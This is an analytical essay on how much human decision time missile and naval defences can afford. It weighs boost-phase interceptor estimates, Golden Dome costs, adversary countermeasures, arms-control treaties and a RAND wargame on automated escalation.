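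The draft the chair circulated in July 2026 kept detailed measures on human judgement and control. In *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Human Rights Watch welcomed the draft's emphasis on the human role. However, the draft dropped a restriction to targets that are military by nature, and the ICRC asked governments to put it back, along with a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. These changes would not hinder a defence that shoots only at missiles, but they would do little to protect friendly fighter aircraft, since both exist mainly to protect civilians and people who can no longer fight.

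UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a further revision dated 3 September, and the group adopted its final report by consensus the next day, according to a UN transcript. According to another transcript, Türkiye said that the references to human judgement and control create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. On that reading, the captain's approval at 22:00 could be enough. A government that reads "context-appropriate" more strictly could also insist on the supervising officer, or on approval of each shot whenever there is time.

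UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but no commitment to binding rules, ABC News reported in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed starting negotiations on a rulebook. The talks required consensus, so any government could block a decision, and campaigners blamed Russia and the United States in particular. For now, each navy sets its own limits on automatic fire within the existing laws of war.

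## What thirty seconds of decision time costs in boost-phase defence

Radar aircraft and extra interceptors do more than give a crew time to decide, so it is hard to say how much of their cost pays for that time. Physicists have, however, calculated what 30 more seconds would require in boost-phase defence, which tries to destroy a long-range ballistic missile in the first minutes of its flight, while its rocket motors are still burning. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) estimates how many interceptors the United States would have to keep in orbit to stop North Korean missiles this way, with and without those 30 seconds.

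### The first minutes of flight

The motors of current intercontinental missiles burn for roughly three to five minutes. In the midcourse phase that follows, the warhead coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes. It then falls through the atmosphere in less than a minute.

A defender can use only part of the boost phase. Satellites first have to detect the launch with confidence. Computers then need some seconds of tracking to produce a firing solution, an estimate of the missile's path good enough to aim an interceptor. The interceptor must arrive before the warhead is moving fast enough to reach its target, which happens slightly before the missile's motors burn out.

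The table gives the Society's times, counted from launch, for two North Korean missiles. The solid-fuelled one burns out much sooner.

| Event | Hwasong-15 (liquid fuel) | Hwasong-18 (solid fuel) |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect the launch | 45 s | 30 s |
| Firing solution | 65 s | 45 s |
| Latest interception that protects Alaska | 260 s | 145 s |
| Latest that protects the northern cities of the other states | 275 s | 155 s |
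| Latest that protects the rest of the country | 285 s | 165 s |
| Motors burn out | 289 s | About 170 s |

If the defender gives up protecting Alaska and the northern cities, it has 220 seconds between the firing solution and the latest possible interception of the liquid-fuelled missile, and 120 seconds for the solid-fuelled one. The interceptor's flight has to fit into that interval, and any time left over is decision time. The defender can't slow the missile, but can gain decision time by keeping interceptors closer to its path.

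### Thirty seconds in orbit

An interceptor in low orbit spends most of its time out of reach of North Korea, so the defender needs hundreds to keep one in reach at all times. To stop ten missiles launched within about three minutes, the defender needs ten times as many, because replacement interceptors take about 200 seconds to move into place.

The next table gives the Society's estimates. The last column shows the cost of the extra interceptors at $19 million to $32 million each, calculated from the Society's figures for their weight and the cost per tonne.

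| Attack | No time to decide | 30 s to decide | Extra interceptors | Cost of the 30 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One liquid-fuelled missile | 400 | 500 | 100 | $2–3 billion |
| Ten liquid-fuelled missiles | 4,000 | 5,500 | 1,500 | $29–49 billion |
| One solid-fuelled missile | 1,600 | 3,600 | 2,000 | $38–65 billion |
| Ten solid-fuelled missiles | 16,000 | 36,000 | 20,000 | $380–650 billion |

In the last row, each second of decision time costs $13 billion to $22 billion. The same 30 seconds increase the number of interceptors needed by at most 38% against liquid-fuelled missiles, but more than double it against solid-fuelled ones. A rough calculation shows why. The Society assumes an interceptor that accelerates at 10 g, ten times the acceleration of gravity, to 4 km a second. It reaches that speed after 41 seconds and 82 km.

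1. Against the liquid-fuelled missile, the interceptor can fly for 220 seconds and cover about 800 km. After a 30-second wait it has 190 seconds and covers about 680 km.
2. Against the solid-fuelled missile, the wait cuts its flight from 120 seconds to 90, and its reach from about 400 km to 280 km.
3. Each interceptor guards an area that grows with the square of its reach. The wait therefore multiplies the number needed by (800/680)², or 1.4, in the first case and by (400/280)², or 2, in the second.

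The Society's figures rise by a factor of 1.25 to 1.4 in the first case and 2.25 in the second. The calculation ignores gravity and the height of the orbit, and its reach of 800 km is less than the Society's figure of about 1,000 km. But it gets the proportions nearly right, including the fourfold difference between 400 and 1,600.

The Society's method, taken from its 2003 study of the same subject, spreads the interceptors roughly evenly and ensures that at least one is within reach of each missile. Most of its assumptions favour the defence. It assumes that every interceptor works, that one is enough for each missile, that North Korea uses no countermeasures, and that Alaska and the northern cities go undefended. The even spacing may be too harsh an assumption, since orbits chosen to concentrate interceptors at the right latitudes could cut the number needed by up to half. The Society doubts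 that a real system could save that much, because the defender does not know in advance where interceptions will happen.

Frederick Lamb, the physicist who chaired the study, has since given slightly higher numbers. His conference talk *The "Golden Dome"* (Lamb, 2026) gives the number of interceptors needed to defend the continental United States with 30 seconds to decide as 4,000 against one solid-fuelled missile and 40,000 against ten. His seminar slides *Golden Dome* (2026) list up to 6,000 and 60,000 for missiles launched from anywhere, with protection against spoofing. Assigning three interceptors to each missile, in case some fail, would raise the last figure to 180,000. The totals depend heavily on what the defender wants to protect and how reliable the interceptors are. The proportional increase from 30 seconds of decision time is the more dependable result, because it depends mainly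 on how long the missile burns.

### What the seconds are for

The American Physical Society counts as decision time any time after the first estimate of the missile's path that the defender can use to check whether the object is an intercontinental missile, another kind of missile or a spoof, to resolve doubts about the state of the defences, or to refine the estimate of the missile's type and path. This is close to the meaning of decision time for the base-case ship, but it doesn't require a person, so software could use all 30 seconds to sort sensor data. Lamb allots the 30 seconds to establishing what kind of rocket it is and whether it is on a test flight or an attack, so an operator would have to form a judgement while that evidence was still arriving.

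Thirty seconds would probably be enough for a trained operator who was already watching to confirm or reject the computer's identification of a single launch, but it would hardly be enough to reach a president. Without that time, the system fires on its first estimate of the rocket's path, when a satellite launch may still look like an attack. A mistake could be very serious, because interceptors chasing a North Korean missile would often meet it over China, and the Society points out that interceptors that missed would come down in China or Russia.

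Better sensors could also give the operator more time to decide. A firing solution that came ten seconds earlier would add ten seconds without requiring more interceptors. The Society accepts that more sensors and machine learning might produce earlier solutions, but says that nobody has yet worked out how much time they would gain.

Against some missiles, no affordable number of interceptors would give a human time to decide, and even a machine would hardly have time. According to Lamb, a missile fired from a submarine could strike an American city after burning for only 100 seconds. Detecting it, estimating its path and deciding whether to fire would take 75 seconds, leaving 25 for the interceptor's flight. Accelerating at 10 g, the interceptor would cover about 30 km in that time. Even if the decision took no time, it would cover only about 140 km, which is probably less than the drop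 from its orbit to the missile.

### Thirty seconds off the Korean coast

Interceptors on ships or high-altitude drones would not orbit out of reach, so the defender would need far fewer. They have to stay within a certain distance of the point where they meet the missile, though, and waiting shortens that distance. For interceptors that reach 5 km a second, the American Physical Society finds that 30 seconds of decision time reduce the radius of the usable area by about 120 km against the Hwasong-15 and 135 km against the Hwasong-18. (At full speed, such an interceptor flies 150 km in 30 seconds, but part of its flight is upward.)

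Much of the area where interceptors would be useful is off limits. Missiles bound for the United States fly north over China, so interceptors in the Sea of Japan have to chase them. The ships or drones carrying the interceptors must also stay outside the range of North Korea's air defences, which the Society puts at 100 or 200 km from the coast.

- Against a Hwasong-15 aimed at Boston, an interceptor that fires at once can work from a strip of sea if those defences reach 100 km, and from almost nowhere if they reach 200 km.
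- Against a Hwasong-15 aimed at Los Angeles, there is room to wait for some seconds before firing.
- Against a Hwasong-18 aimed at Boston from the north of the country, no safe position works, even with automatic fire.
- Against a Hwasong-18 aimed at Los Angeles, a very small area works if the defences reach 100 km, and a 30-second wait eliminates it.

The defender can't make up for those 30 seconds by adding ships, because there is nowhere to put them. Geography and politics set this limit along with physics. Interceptors in Russia or China would meet the missiles head-on, which would make interception much easier, but the Society thinks the United States cannot count on either country's permission.

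### Why choose the boost phase at all

A defence that waits until the midcourse phase has 20 to 30 minutes, compared with two to four in the boost phase. Physics leaves little time only if a government has chosen, as a matter of policy, to attack the missile while its engines are still burning.

One good reason to intercept missiles in the boost phase is that decoys are hard to tell from warheads in midcourse. In space there is no air to slow a light object more than a heavy one, so a balloon shaped like a warhead follows the same path as a warhead. Lamb notes that an attacker can release dozens of decoys with each warhead, or put the warhead inside a balloon so that it looks like a decoy. The only system that now defends the continental United States against intercontinental missiles works in midcourse, with 44 interceptors in Alaska and California. It has failed in tests as often as it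 has succeeded, and Lamb adds that the tests seem never to have included complex countermeasures.

A missile that is still burning has usually not released its warheads or decoys, and its hot exhaust makes it easy for sensors to detect. One successful interception stops everything on board, wherever it was heading. Officials also want more than one chance to shoot. Marc Berkowitz, the assistant secretary of defense for space policy, told senators in April 2026 that additional layers would complicate an enemy's planning and provide more opportunities to destroy a missile (Senate Armed Services Committee, *To Receive Testimony on the Department of Defense Missile Defense Activities*, 2026).

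Michael Griffin, a former head of research at the Pentagon, strongly advocates American control of space but opposes using orbiting interceptors against burning missiles. In the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *Virtual CRT Space Based Interceptors*, a discussion held in August 2025, he called this "basically a fool's errand" because an interceptor would so rarely be close enough. He would rather use orbiting interceptors in midcourse, where they have 10 or 20 minutes, and have each release several small kill vehicles to hit everything that might be a warhead. Lamb replies that this brings back the decoy problem and only makes the defence more expensive.

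The extra minutes in midcourse defence help an operator judge whether a rocket is an attack on the United States. This becomes much clearer once the rocket's motors have stopped and computers can project its path, and it is the question on which human judgement matters most. The extra time may not help identify the warhead among thirty objects. The answer may be no clearer after 20 minutes than after five, and an operator is unlikely to see a difference that the sensors miss. Midcourse defence therefore makes it easier to avoid firing by mistake, but it may not stop the warhead. Anyone who considers an accidental shot over China the greater danger has a reason to prefer it, while anyone who expects decoys to defeat it has a reason to accept the short decision time of boost-phase defence.

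### What supporters reply

CSIS's *Golden Dome One Year In* (2026) contains the main responses to estimates like the Society's. Golden Dome is the US missile shield that President Trump ordered in January 2025, and space-based interceptors are its most disputed part.

Kari Bingen, who directs aerospace security research at CSIS, argues that older studies found such interceptors feasible but too expensive, and that launch costs have since fallen by a factor of ten or more. Companies can also mass-produce satellites now. The American Physical Society largely accepts this. It cites about $3 million a tonne for building and launching SpaceX's Starlink communications satellites, against $32 million to $54 million in its own estimate. At Starlink's price, the 20,000 extra interceptors in the last row of the table would cost about $36 billion. But the Society doubts that a weapon that must work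 almost every time could be built so cheaply, and notes that no Pentagon purchase has yet achieved such savings for a whole system. Cheaper launches would also leave the number of interceptors needed for each extra second of decision time unchanged, although they would lower the price of that second.

The Society's numbers are for an attack of one to ten missiles. Tom Karako, also of CSIS, says the shield will be limited and doesn't have to defeat a thousand missiles, which is a fair answer to estimates for a perfect defence but not to the Society's.

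Bingen's other, stronger reply is that the space layer doesn't have to do everything, because other layers can shoot at whatever it misses. If so, the space layer could hold its fire when the evidence is doubtful and leave the missile to the midcourse interceptors. The United States would then get some of the benefit of decision time without buying 20,000 more interceptors, but the midcourse interceptors might have to find the warhead among decoys.

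The official and independent cost estimates are far apart. The Congressional Budget Office's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) puts a system with the capabilities Trump ordered at about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, estimates $185 billion over ten years. The two totals cover different periods and probably different systems. Guetlein says outside estimates misunderstand the design, and the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has refused to brief the budget office on Golden Dome.

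At the Society's prices, the 3,600 interceptors that allow 30 seconds of decision time against one solid-fuelled missile would take $69 billion to $117 billion of Guetlein's budget, before any replacements. Griffin expects the fleet might need replacing every five to ten years. An older CBO estimate that Lamb cites is about $540 billion for 2,000 interceptors over 20 years. These estimates leave the cost of 30 seconds uncertain by roughly a factor of ten.

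### Who would approve the shot

Officials present Golden Dome as a way of giving leaders more time. In the Reagan Foundation's *Defending the Homeland* (2025), Guetlein said that the country has "to provide decision space" to the president, and Air Force Secretary Troy Meink wanted to give the president more time and more options. Lamb warns that boost-phase defence would instead cut decision time in a crisis to a few tens of seconds. They are talking about different decisions. A president who expects the shield to stop a lone missile has less reason to retaliate before it lands, but a person or program must decide within seconds whether to fire the interceptors. Daniel Karbler, a retired general on the CSIS panel, asked for more decision time for national leaders and for authority to fire to be held at the lowest possible level.

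Lisa Porter, formerly Griffin's deputy at the Pentagon, told the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance that the timelines for the second decision rule out a human in the loop or on it. Her example is an interceptor that has about seven seconds after its last update from the ground to find a hypersonic glider. Those seconds come after launch, so the example shows that the interceptor must steer itself, but it doesn't show that a person has no time to approve the shot. Her better argument is that a person would have too many missiles to deal with. She accepts that 20 minutes each is plenty for one or two, but she expects China to fire many at once.

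During a dispute with the AI company Anthropic in March 2026, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, gave the example of a Chinese hypersonic missile that leaves the United States 90 seconds to respond, SecurityWeek reports. Pirate Wires connects the figure with interceptors in space. Such a missile would take far longer than 90 seconds to reach the American mainland from China. The figure is plausible as the time available for one way of stopping the missile, but not as the total time the country has to respond.

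Guetlein has been more cautious. In September 2026 he said that the system can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and move towards automation as the threat accelerates. Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, support the programme but object that this doesn't settle who decides how much to automate. They want rules written and rehearsed in advance, as in Israel, where a radar detection can set off a public warning with no person involved. But a false warning sends people to a shelter for a few minutes, while a mistaken interceptor launch could destroy another country's rocket.

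The number of interceptors also limits how long the system can wait for human approval. Suppose the United States puts 1,600 in orbit, enough to defend against one solid-fuelled missile if they fire automatically. If they have to wait 30 seconds for a person to approve, each covers less than half as much area, and perhaps half the time none would be within reach of the missile. Requiring human approval in peacetime would therefore leave gaps in the defence. According to the Arms Control Association, Golden Dome's first priority is to stop a surprise attack on the country's leaders or an attack by a rogue state, and either could come while the system is still on its peacetime setting. Flight tests of the interceptors begin in 2027, so before the Pentagon decides how many to buy, it can still decide how long they should be able to wait.

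## Whether the time gained survives an adversary's response

A defender can rarely gain decision time in secret, because radar aircraft are hard to hide, satellites photograph missile batteries, and parliaments debate the budgets. The objection to paying for more time is that the enemy will then try to remove it. If a navy puts its radar in an aircraft, the enemy can build faster or stealthier missiles, launch them from closer, launch more of them at once, or destroy the aircraft. On this view, after a few rounds of responses, only a machine can react in time. A country should therefore automate early, because spending money on decision time only delays that outcome. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (2018) reports one version of the argument, in which combat speeds up until people cannot react fast enough.

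### York's warning

Herbert York, a physicist who had directed the Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory and then Pentagon research, feared this outcome in 1970. A UC San Diego press release about his book *Race to Oblivion* quotes the warning that life-and-death decisions were "passing from the hands of statesmen and politicians to lower-level officers". York expected that computers and the technicians who program them would eventually make these decisions.

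*Herbert York's statement to Subcommittee on Arms Control, under Senate Foreign Relations* (1970) describes how this could happen. The Soviet Union had put about 70 interceptors around Moscow. The United States responded by fitting its missiles with several warheads, each aimed at a separate target, which would add around 5,000 warheads to those aimed at the Soviet Union. Soviet engineers began developing multiple warheads too. American officials feared these would destroy US missiles in their silos, and decided to defend the silos with interceptors.

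York doubted that anyone would trust those interceptors for long. The Pentagon would then turn to the surest and cheapest way to save its missiles, launching them before the Soviet warheads arrived. That would leave between a few minutes and perhaps 20 minutes to decide. York thought this was so little time that the decision would fall to a computer, a "pre-programmed President" or a delegate following a plan.

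York's reasoning supports the claim that adversaries respond, but he did not conclude that the United States should automate. If the Soviet Union also adopted launch on warning, Americans would depend on Soviet computers whose quality they could not check. York wanted both countries to limit their weapons so that neither would need to decide quickly.

The prediction came partly true. Both countries prepared to launch on warning, but neither is known to have given a computer the authority to start a nuclear war. Perimeter, a Soviet system for passing on launch orders after an attack has killed the leadership, comes closest, though most accounts describe officers in a bunker as part of it. Some of its designers said it gave leaders more time, because they could wait out a doubtful warning without losing the ability to retaliate.

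### Faster and stealthier missiles

In the 1980s the Soviet Navy introduced the Moskit, a sea-skimming missile that flies at two to three times the speed of sound. In the base case, increasing the missile's speed from 290 metres a second to Mach 3 leaves the crew 2 seconds instead of 57, a larger reduction than any other change to the missile itself produces.

That speed requires a heavier missile and reduces its range. A Moskit weighs more than four tonnes, about six times as much as an Exocet, so a ship or aircraft can carry fewer of them. Drag grows roughly with the square of speed, so a missile flying three and a half times as fast at the same height needs about 12 times as much energy for each kilometre. BrahMos, an Indian-Russian missile of similar speed, originally had a range of about 290 km if it flew high for most of the way, but only about 120 km if it stayed low throughout. At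 a height of 14 km, it would be above the base-case ship's horizon from 500 km away, so the attacker has to choose between long range and appearing late.

Many navies decided that speed was not worth these drawbacks. The US Navy's newest long-range anti-ship missile is subsonic and relies on stealth and autonomous route planning. A subsonic Exocet destroyed HMS Sheffield in 1982, and Ukraine sank the Russian cruiser Moskva with subsonic Neptunes in April 2022.

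Stealth reduces the defender's time less than speed does when the defender has a radar aircraft. A missile's radar echo must be 16 times weaker to halve the range at which the aircraft detects it. Even at half the range, the crew would still have 10 minutes against a subsonic missile, which is more than it needs.

### Solid fuel

Solid fuel reduces the defender's time before launch as well as after it. York told the senators that engineers had designed the Atlas, the first American intercontinental missile, to launch within 15 minutes because they expected about 15 minutes of warning. One of the main reasons for replacing it with the Titan II and the solid-fuelled Minuteman was to launch even sooner, which left an enemy watching for preparations with less to see.

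North Korea first flew its solid-fuelled Hwasong-18 in April 2023, five and a half years after the liquid-fuelled Hwasong-15. The new missile's motors burn out sooner, which cuts the time available for boost-phase interception by 100 seconds, so a defender would need many more orbiting interceptors against it. But North Korea had to learn to cast very large solid motors without flaws, and its launch vehicles must always carry the missile's full weight of fuel.

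It is hard to say how much of this expense went towards gaining the 100 seconds. A missile that needs no fuelling is easier to hide and more likely to survive an attack, so North Korea had reason to build it even if nobody was planning boost-phase defences. A defender can therefore lose time to a change the enemy made for another purpose. The Hwasong-18 leaves a midcourse defence with almost as much time as before, though, because the warhead still coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes.

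### Launching from inside the target country

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked several Russian air bases with 117 small drones, which its security service had hidden in wooden cabins on lorries. One of the bases, Belaya in Siberia, is about 4,300 km from Ukraine. A drone flying that distance at 50 metres a second would need 24 hours. A small drone launched from a lorry 5 km away and flying at 20 metres a second needs about four minutes.

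The drones probably cost less than $1 million in total. Ukraine said they hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that about 20 were hit and half of those destroyed. The greater burden was the year and a half of preparation and the risk that Russia would discover the lorries. The method is now harder to repeat because guards know to look for it.

Israel used a similar approach against Iran on 13 June. According to Israeli officials, Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, used drones and other weapons it had smuggled in to attack missile launchers and air defences near Tehran and elsewhere. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Rising Lion’s Air Offensive* (2026) puts the first strikes by fighter aircraft at about 3 a.m. Israel time, with five waves completed by 6:25. The fighters had to fly more than 1,000 km, which takes over an hour at 250 metres a second, while weapons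 already inside Iran needed only minutes.

These attacks removed almost all the warning that distance had provided, but they are weak evidence that defences should fire automatically. A guard who sees a small drone four minutes away has time to decide to shoot, but also needs a gun or jammer that works against it. The Russian bombers were also parked in the open. Searching lorries and putting aircraft under cover would have helped more than a faster decision.

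### Attacks on radars

Israel had also been attacking Iran's radars for more than a year. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Shallow Ramparts* (2025) describes an April 2024 strike on the radar of an S-300 anti-aircraft battery near Isfahan, and attacks that October on two early-warning radars near the Iraqi border. Anonymous officials said that Israel had destroyed the remaining S-300s, but there was little hard evidence for this. Whatever the exact losses, Iran entered the June war with less radar warning than it had once had.

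Iran did the same to the United States and its partners when war broke out again on 28 February 2026. Satellite images in a CNN report carried by ABC17 News show that Iran apparently destroyed an AN/TPY-2, the main radar of a THAAD missile defence battery, in Jordan. An American official later confirmed the loss, according to ARY News' *Iran destroys $300M US missile defence radar in Jordan*, a repost of a Bloomberg story. CNN says the radar cost just under half a billion dollars. The War Zone's *Iranian Attacks On Prized Missile Defense Radars Are A Wake-Up Call* (2026) reports that Iran also damaged a much larger fixed radar in Qatar on the first day. ABC News (2026) says that radar reportedly cost $1.1 billion and describes a video of an apparent drone hitting a radar dome in Bahrain.

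Radar aircraft, which can detect targets hundreds of kilometres away in flight, are also vulnerable because they are easy to hit on the ground. The Space Review cites a report that an Iranian attack on a Saudi air base on 27 March damaged an American E-3.

Iranian attack drones cost perhaps $35,000 each. The Jerusalem Post (2026) counts more than 3,000 drones and about 1,000 ballistic missiles launched at the Gulf states. At that price, the drones cost about $105 million in total, or a third of the lower estimate for the one radar in Jordan. The ballistic missiles cost far more, and the public accounts do not establish which weapon destroyed the radar. If it was a drone from Iran, more than 800 km away, it had been flying for over four hours, so the defenders' problem was not a lack of time.

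How much time these losses took from anyone is much less certain than their cost. On the evening of 6 March, Israelis received only one to three minutes' notice before the sirens, instead of the usual four to eight. Some people blamed the damaged American radars. Fabian (2026), in *IDF*, considers this highly unlikely, because the damage was already several days old and the next attacks that night again brought three to seven minutes' notice. The Israeli army attributed the short notice to unspecified operational factors. The Jerusalem Post (2026) reports that the three alerts came three, one and two minutes before the sirens. These are warnings to civilians, so they do not show how long the missile defence crews had.

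Jewish Insider's *Why Israelis are still running for shelter after most of Iran's missiles* (2026) cites a study by JINSA, an American policy institute, which found that the defences still intercepted 90% of Iran's missiles and drones even though attacks on radars and communication links had weakened them. Other sensors evidently made up for some of the damage.

More sensors and links also give an enemy more to attack. *Integrated Technologies, Fragmented Governance* (Ariga, 2026) makes this point about missile warning in Northeast Asia, where data pass through several layers of automated processing before reaching a person. Each layer speeds up the warning but adds another place where the warning can fail. A ten-minute gain that depends on one radar aircraft is more fragile than a five-minute gain from twenty towers.

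### Slow weapons and lasting gains

Iran's decision to build so many drones suggests that attackers do not always try to remove decision time. Three quarters of the weapons in The Jerusalem Post's count were of this slower kind. A drone crossing 250 km of the Gulf at 50 metres a second takes more than 80 minutes, compared with a few minutes for a ballistic missile. Drones are useful because they are cheap enough to exhaust the defender's interceptors and, in large enough numbers, to saturate the crews. An attacker with a limited budget has to choose between more weapons and faster ones.

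Some gains in warning time have lasted for decades. In the late 1960s the United States planned a missile defence called Sentinel, whose long-range radar would have detected warheads 10 to 15 minutes after launch. TIME's *The ABM* puts the warning time left after detection at 15 minutes. In 1970 the United States began to put satellites into orbit that detect the heat of a launch, which extended the warning to nearly the full half-hour flight. No attacker has found a way to hide the exhaust of an intercontinental missile. Soviet submarines could reduce the warning by firing from near the American coast, but the satellites detected those launches too.

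Missile submarines give a president more time to decide. The United States has sent them on patrol since 1960, and because an enemy cannot reliably find them, a president can wait for an attack to be confirmed and still retaliate. The enemy's warheads may arrive just as quickly, but less depends on responding before they land. This works for deterrence because retaliation can come after the attack, whereas a ship trying to stop a missile must act before it hits.

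### What a second costs each side

A fair test of the objection compares what the attacker pays to remove a second of decision time with what the defender pays to add one. Suppose an attacker could replace 200 subsonic missiles with Mach 3 missiles that cost $2 million more each. The defender can keep a radar aircraft above the base-case ship, which requires four aircraft and costs about $1.6 billion. The attacker can then send 100 drones, at $35,000 each, to the aircraft's base. The missile and drone prices are illustrative assumptions.

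| Move | Cost | Change in decision time | Cost per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker buys faster missiles | $400 million | 55 s less | $7 million |
| Defender adds a radar aircraft | $1.6 billion | 5½ min more | $5 million |
| Attacker destroys the aircraft on the ground | $3.5 million | 5½ min less | $10,000 |

The attacker has to pay to make each missile faster, while the defender pays for a radar that works against all of them. If the attacker has more than about 130 missiles to replace, it pays more per second of decision time than the defender does. With 50, it pays less than $2 million a second. The defender's cost per ship falls if one aircraft protects several ships, but rises if the ships are far apart.

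An attack on the radar, if it succeeds, costs about 1/500 as much per second of decision time as protecting the ship with the radar. Even if only one such attack in ten succeeded, the attacker would pay about $100,000 a second. The defender might bring in replacements within days, and the aircraft in the air would survive until it had to land, but a few days may be all the attacker wants. The threat to sensors is therefore the most serious part of the objection, because faster missiles are a more expensive way to achieve the same thing.

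The defender can also respond cheaply by spreading the aircraft over several bases, moving mobile radars often, and putting up decoys. A cover costing less than $400,000 might stop the kind of small drone that Ukraine used, though not a ballistic missile. Once a defender has one good radar, protecting it and adding a simple backup may gain more time per dollar than buying a longer-range radar.

The test should count only the seconds that someone needs. If an operator needs 30 seconds to check an identification, a response that cuts the decision time from 20 minutes to 10 removes none of the needed time, while one that cuts it from 57 seconds to 2 removes 28 of those 30 seconds. By this measure, the attacker's first move in the table and the defender's reply both matter much more than their price per second suggests.

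### Agreements to keep time

Governments can also agree not to remove each other's time. The clearest example concerns the Pershing II, a ballistic missile with a range of about 1,800 km that the United States began to station in West Germany in 1983. Ignoring the air and the curve of the Earth, the flight time on the path that needs the least energy is

t ≈ √(2R/g)

where R is the range and g is the acceleration of gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. For 1,800 km, this gives 606 seconds, or about 10 minutes. A missile from the United States took 30, so the Pershing II removed about 20 minutes from the warning of any Soviet commander within its reach.

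The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed almost 2,700 of them, including every deployed Pershing II and the Soviet SS-20s it was meant to counter. *Banning Ballistic Missiles*, an older essay that a blog reposted in 2020, calls the treaty a first step to "lengthen the fuse". The treaty did not cover missiles on submarines, which could arrive about as quickly from nearby waters, so Soviet leaders did not get back the full 20 minutes against every threat.

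The treaty lasted until August 2019, when the United States withdrew because it had concluded that Russia was deploying a banned missile, the 9M729. This is a subsonic cruise missile that would take more than two hours to fly 2,000 km, so the treaty's collapse was not caused by one side wanting a weapon that could arrive in ten minutes. The United States also objected that China had never joined and had many missiles in the banned range.

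The treaty preserved decision time for about three decades, but that gain was lost within a few years of its end, as Russia and the United States deployed weapons with shorter flight times. Russia fired the Oreshnik, an intermediate-range ballistic missile, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro in November 2024, and in December 2025 Russia and Belarus announced that the missile was on duty in Belarus. Minsk is about 1,000 km from Berlin, a flight of some 7½ minutes by the same formula. In April 2024 the United States sent the Philippines its Typhon launcher, which can fire Tomahawk cruise missiles at targets well beyond the old 500 km limit.

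In the early 1990s, physicists proposed limiting missiles' flight paths instead of the missiles themselves. A missile fired on a depressed trajectory, at 20 degrees instead of 45, covers 1,800 km in about 6 minutes instead of 10, but needs about 25% more speed. A ban on testing these trajectories would be fairly easy to verify, because satellites and radars can track tests. Without tests, a military could not be sure that its warheads would survive the extra heating and land accurately. No treaty has adopted the idea, and a ban would be harder to write today because gliders and manoeuvring warheads fly low paths for reasons other than saving time.

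Another proposal was to keep missile submarines away from an opponent's coast. This would add several minutes of decision time, but verifying a submarine's position would also show an enemy where to attack it.

Agreements that restrict weapons are poorly suited to the base case because dozens of states, as well as the Houthis, own anti-ship missiles. Rules about behaviour are more promising at sea. The Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972, forbids their ships to simulate attacks by aiming missile launchers or guns at each other. This gives crews fewer alarming signs to interpret in peacetime, though it does not slow a missile.

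### RAND's wargame

If both sides automate instead, the speed of the machines could itself be dangerous. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), from the American research organisation RAND, includes a wargame about a future conflict in East Asia. Yuna Wong, who led the study, explains in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the scenario had China dominating East Asia, the Americans, Japanese and South Koreans seeking to counterbalance it, and all sides using AI and autonomous systems. The researchers asked whether decisions at machine speed could make a conflict escalate at machine speed.

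The Sasakawa Peace Foundation gives a move-by-move account. The United States began with a cyberattack on a Chinese aircraft carrier. American and Japanese ships then exercised near the disputed Senkaku Islands with their missile defences on fully automatic, and China only watched. On the advice of its AI, China sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port, which puzzled the Americans. When the blockade failed, China began a submarine campaign, sinking an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship and shooting down uncrewed aircraft that were hunting its submarines. The United States and Japan then sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths. China fired missiles at the American and Japanese fleets, which withdrew with casualties.

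RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. The Foundation's account supports a less specific conclusion. The two sides misunderstood each other's machines and were more willing to attack uncrewed equipment, but the first deadly step came after the Americans and Japanese had judged China's behaviour unacceptable. Nothing in the account suggests that a few more seconds would have prevented it. The automatic missile defences did not start the fighting, and the Foundation considers defensive systems less likely than offensive ones to cause escalation, apart from the risk of shooting down a civilian aircraft.

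One finding in the same account could support the case for automation. China left more decisions to machines and kept the initiative, while the United States and Japan relied more on people and mostly reacted. Their approach was less escalatory, but it let China choose when to escalate.

RAND calls the study exploratory. People played the game, so it could not measure how fast real systems would escalate, and different players might have made different choices. Comparing levels of automation would require repeated games that differed only in that respect. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* comes closer to this design. Its 2023 crisis games were run as a randomised trial, but they tested how players responded to a rival's AI, not how fast weapons should fire. Hagerott, in *Limits to Automated & AI-Controlled Military Systems*, describes a bias in the opposite direction, in which military wargames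 about future technology assumed that speed was an advantage when they should have tested it.

### From "they will respond" to "automate now"

There is good evidence that adversaries respond, but it supports automating a defence now only if the response can also be shown to leave less time than a person needs for the task. In 2019 two American analysts, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, proposed an automated nuclear response because new Russian weapons were shortening the time available to the president. A reply in War on the Rocks rejected that premise, arguing that the new missiles had not changed the strategic situation. The missile flight time York gave, half an hour, is still roughly correct.

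Whether automation helps also depends on how the adversary responds. It works against a Mach 3 sea-skimming missile that appears at the ship's horizon, because a machine can fire in time when a person has 2 seconds to react. It does little against a drone launched from a lorry beside an unprotected base. If an enemy has blinded the radar, neither the computer nor the crew has the data it would have provided.

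The enemy will adapt to the automation too. The example rule lets the base-case ship fire automatically at up to four tracks flying faster than 250 metres a second. An enemy who learned of the rule could send missiles at 240 metres a second, or use up the limit with four cheap, fast decoys. The rule also stops automatic fire when the ship's data link fails, to protect friendly aircraft. An enemy could therefore disable the ship's fastest defence by jamming the link just before attacking. If the captain removes that safeguard, the ship will fire automatically when its crew knows least about where friendly aircraft are.

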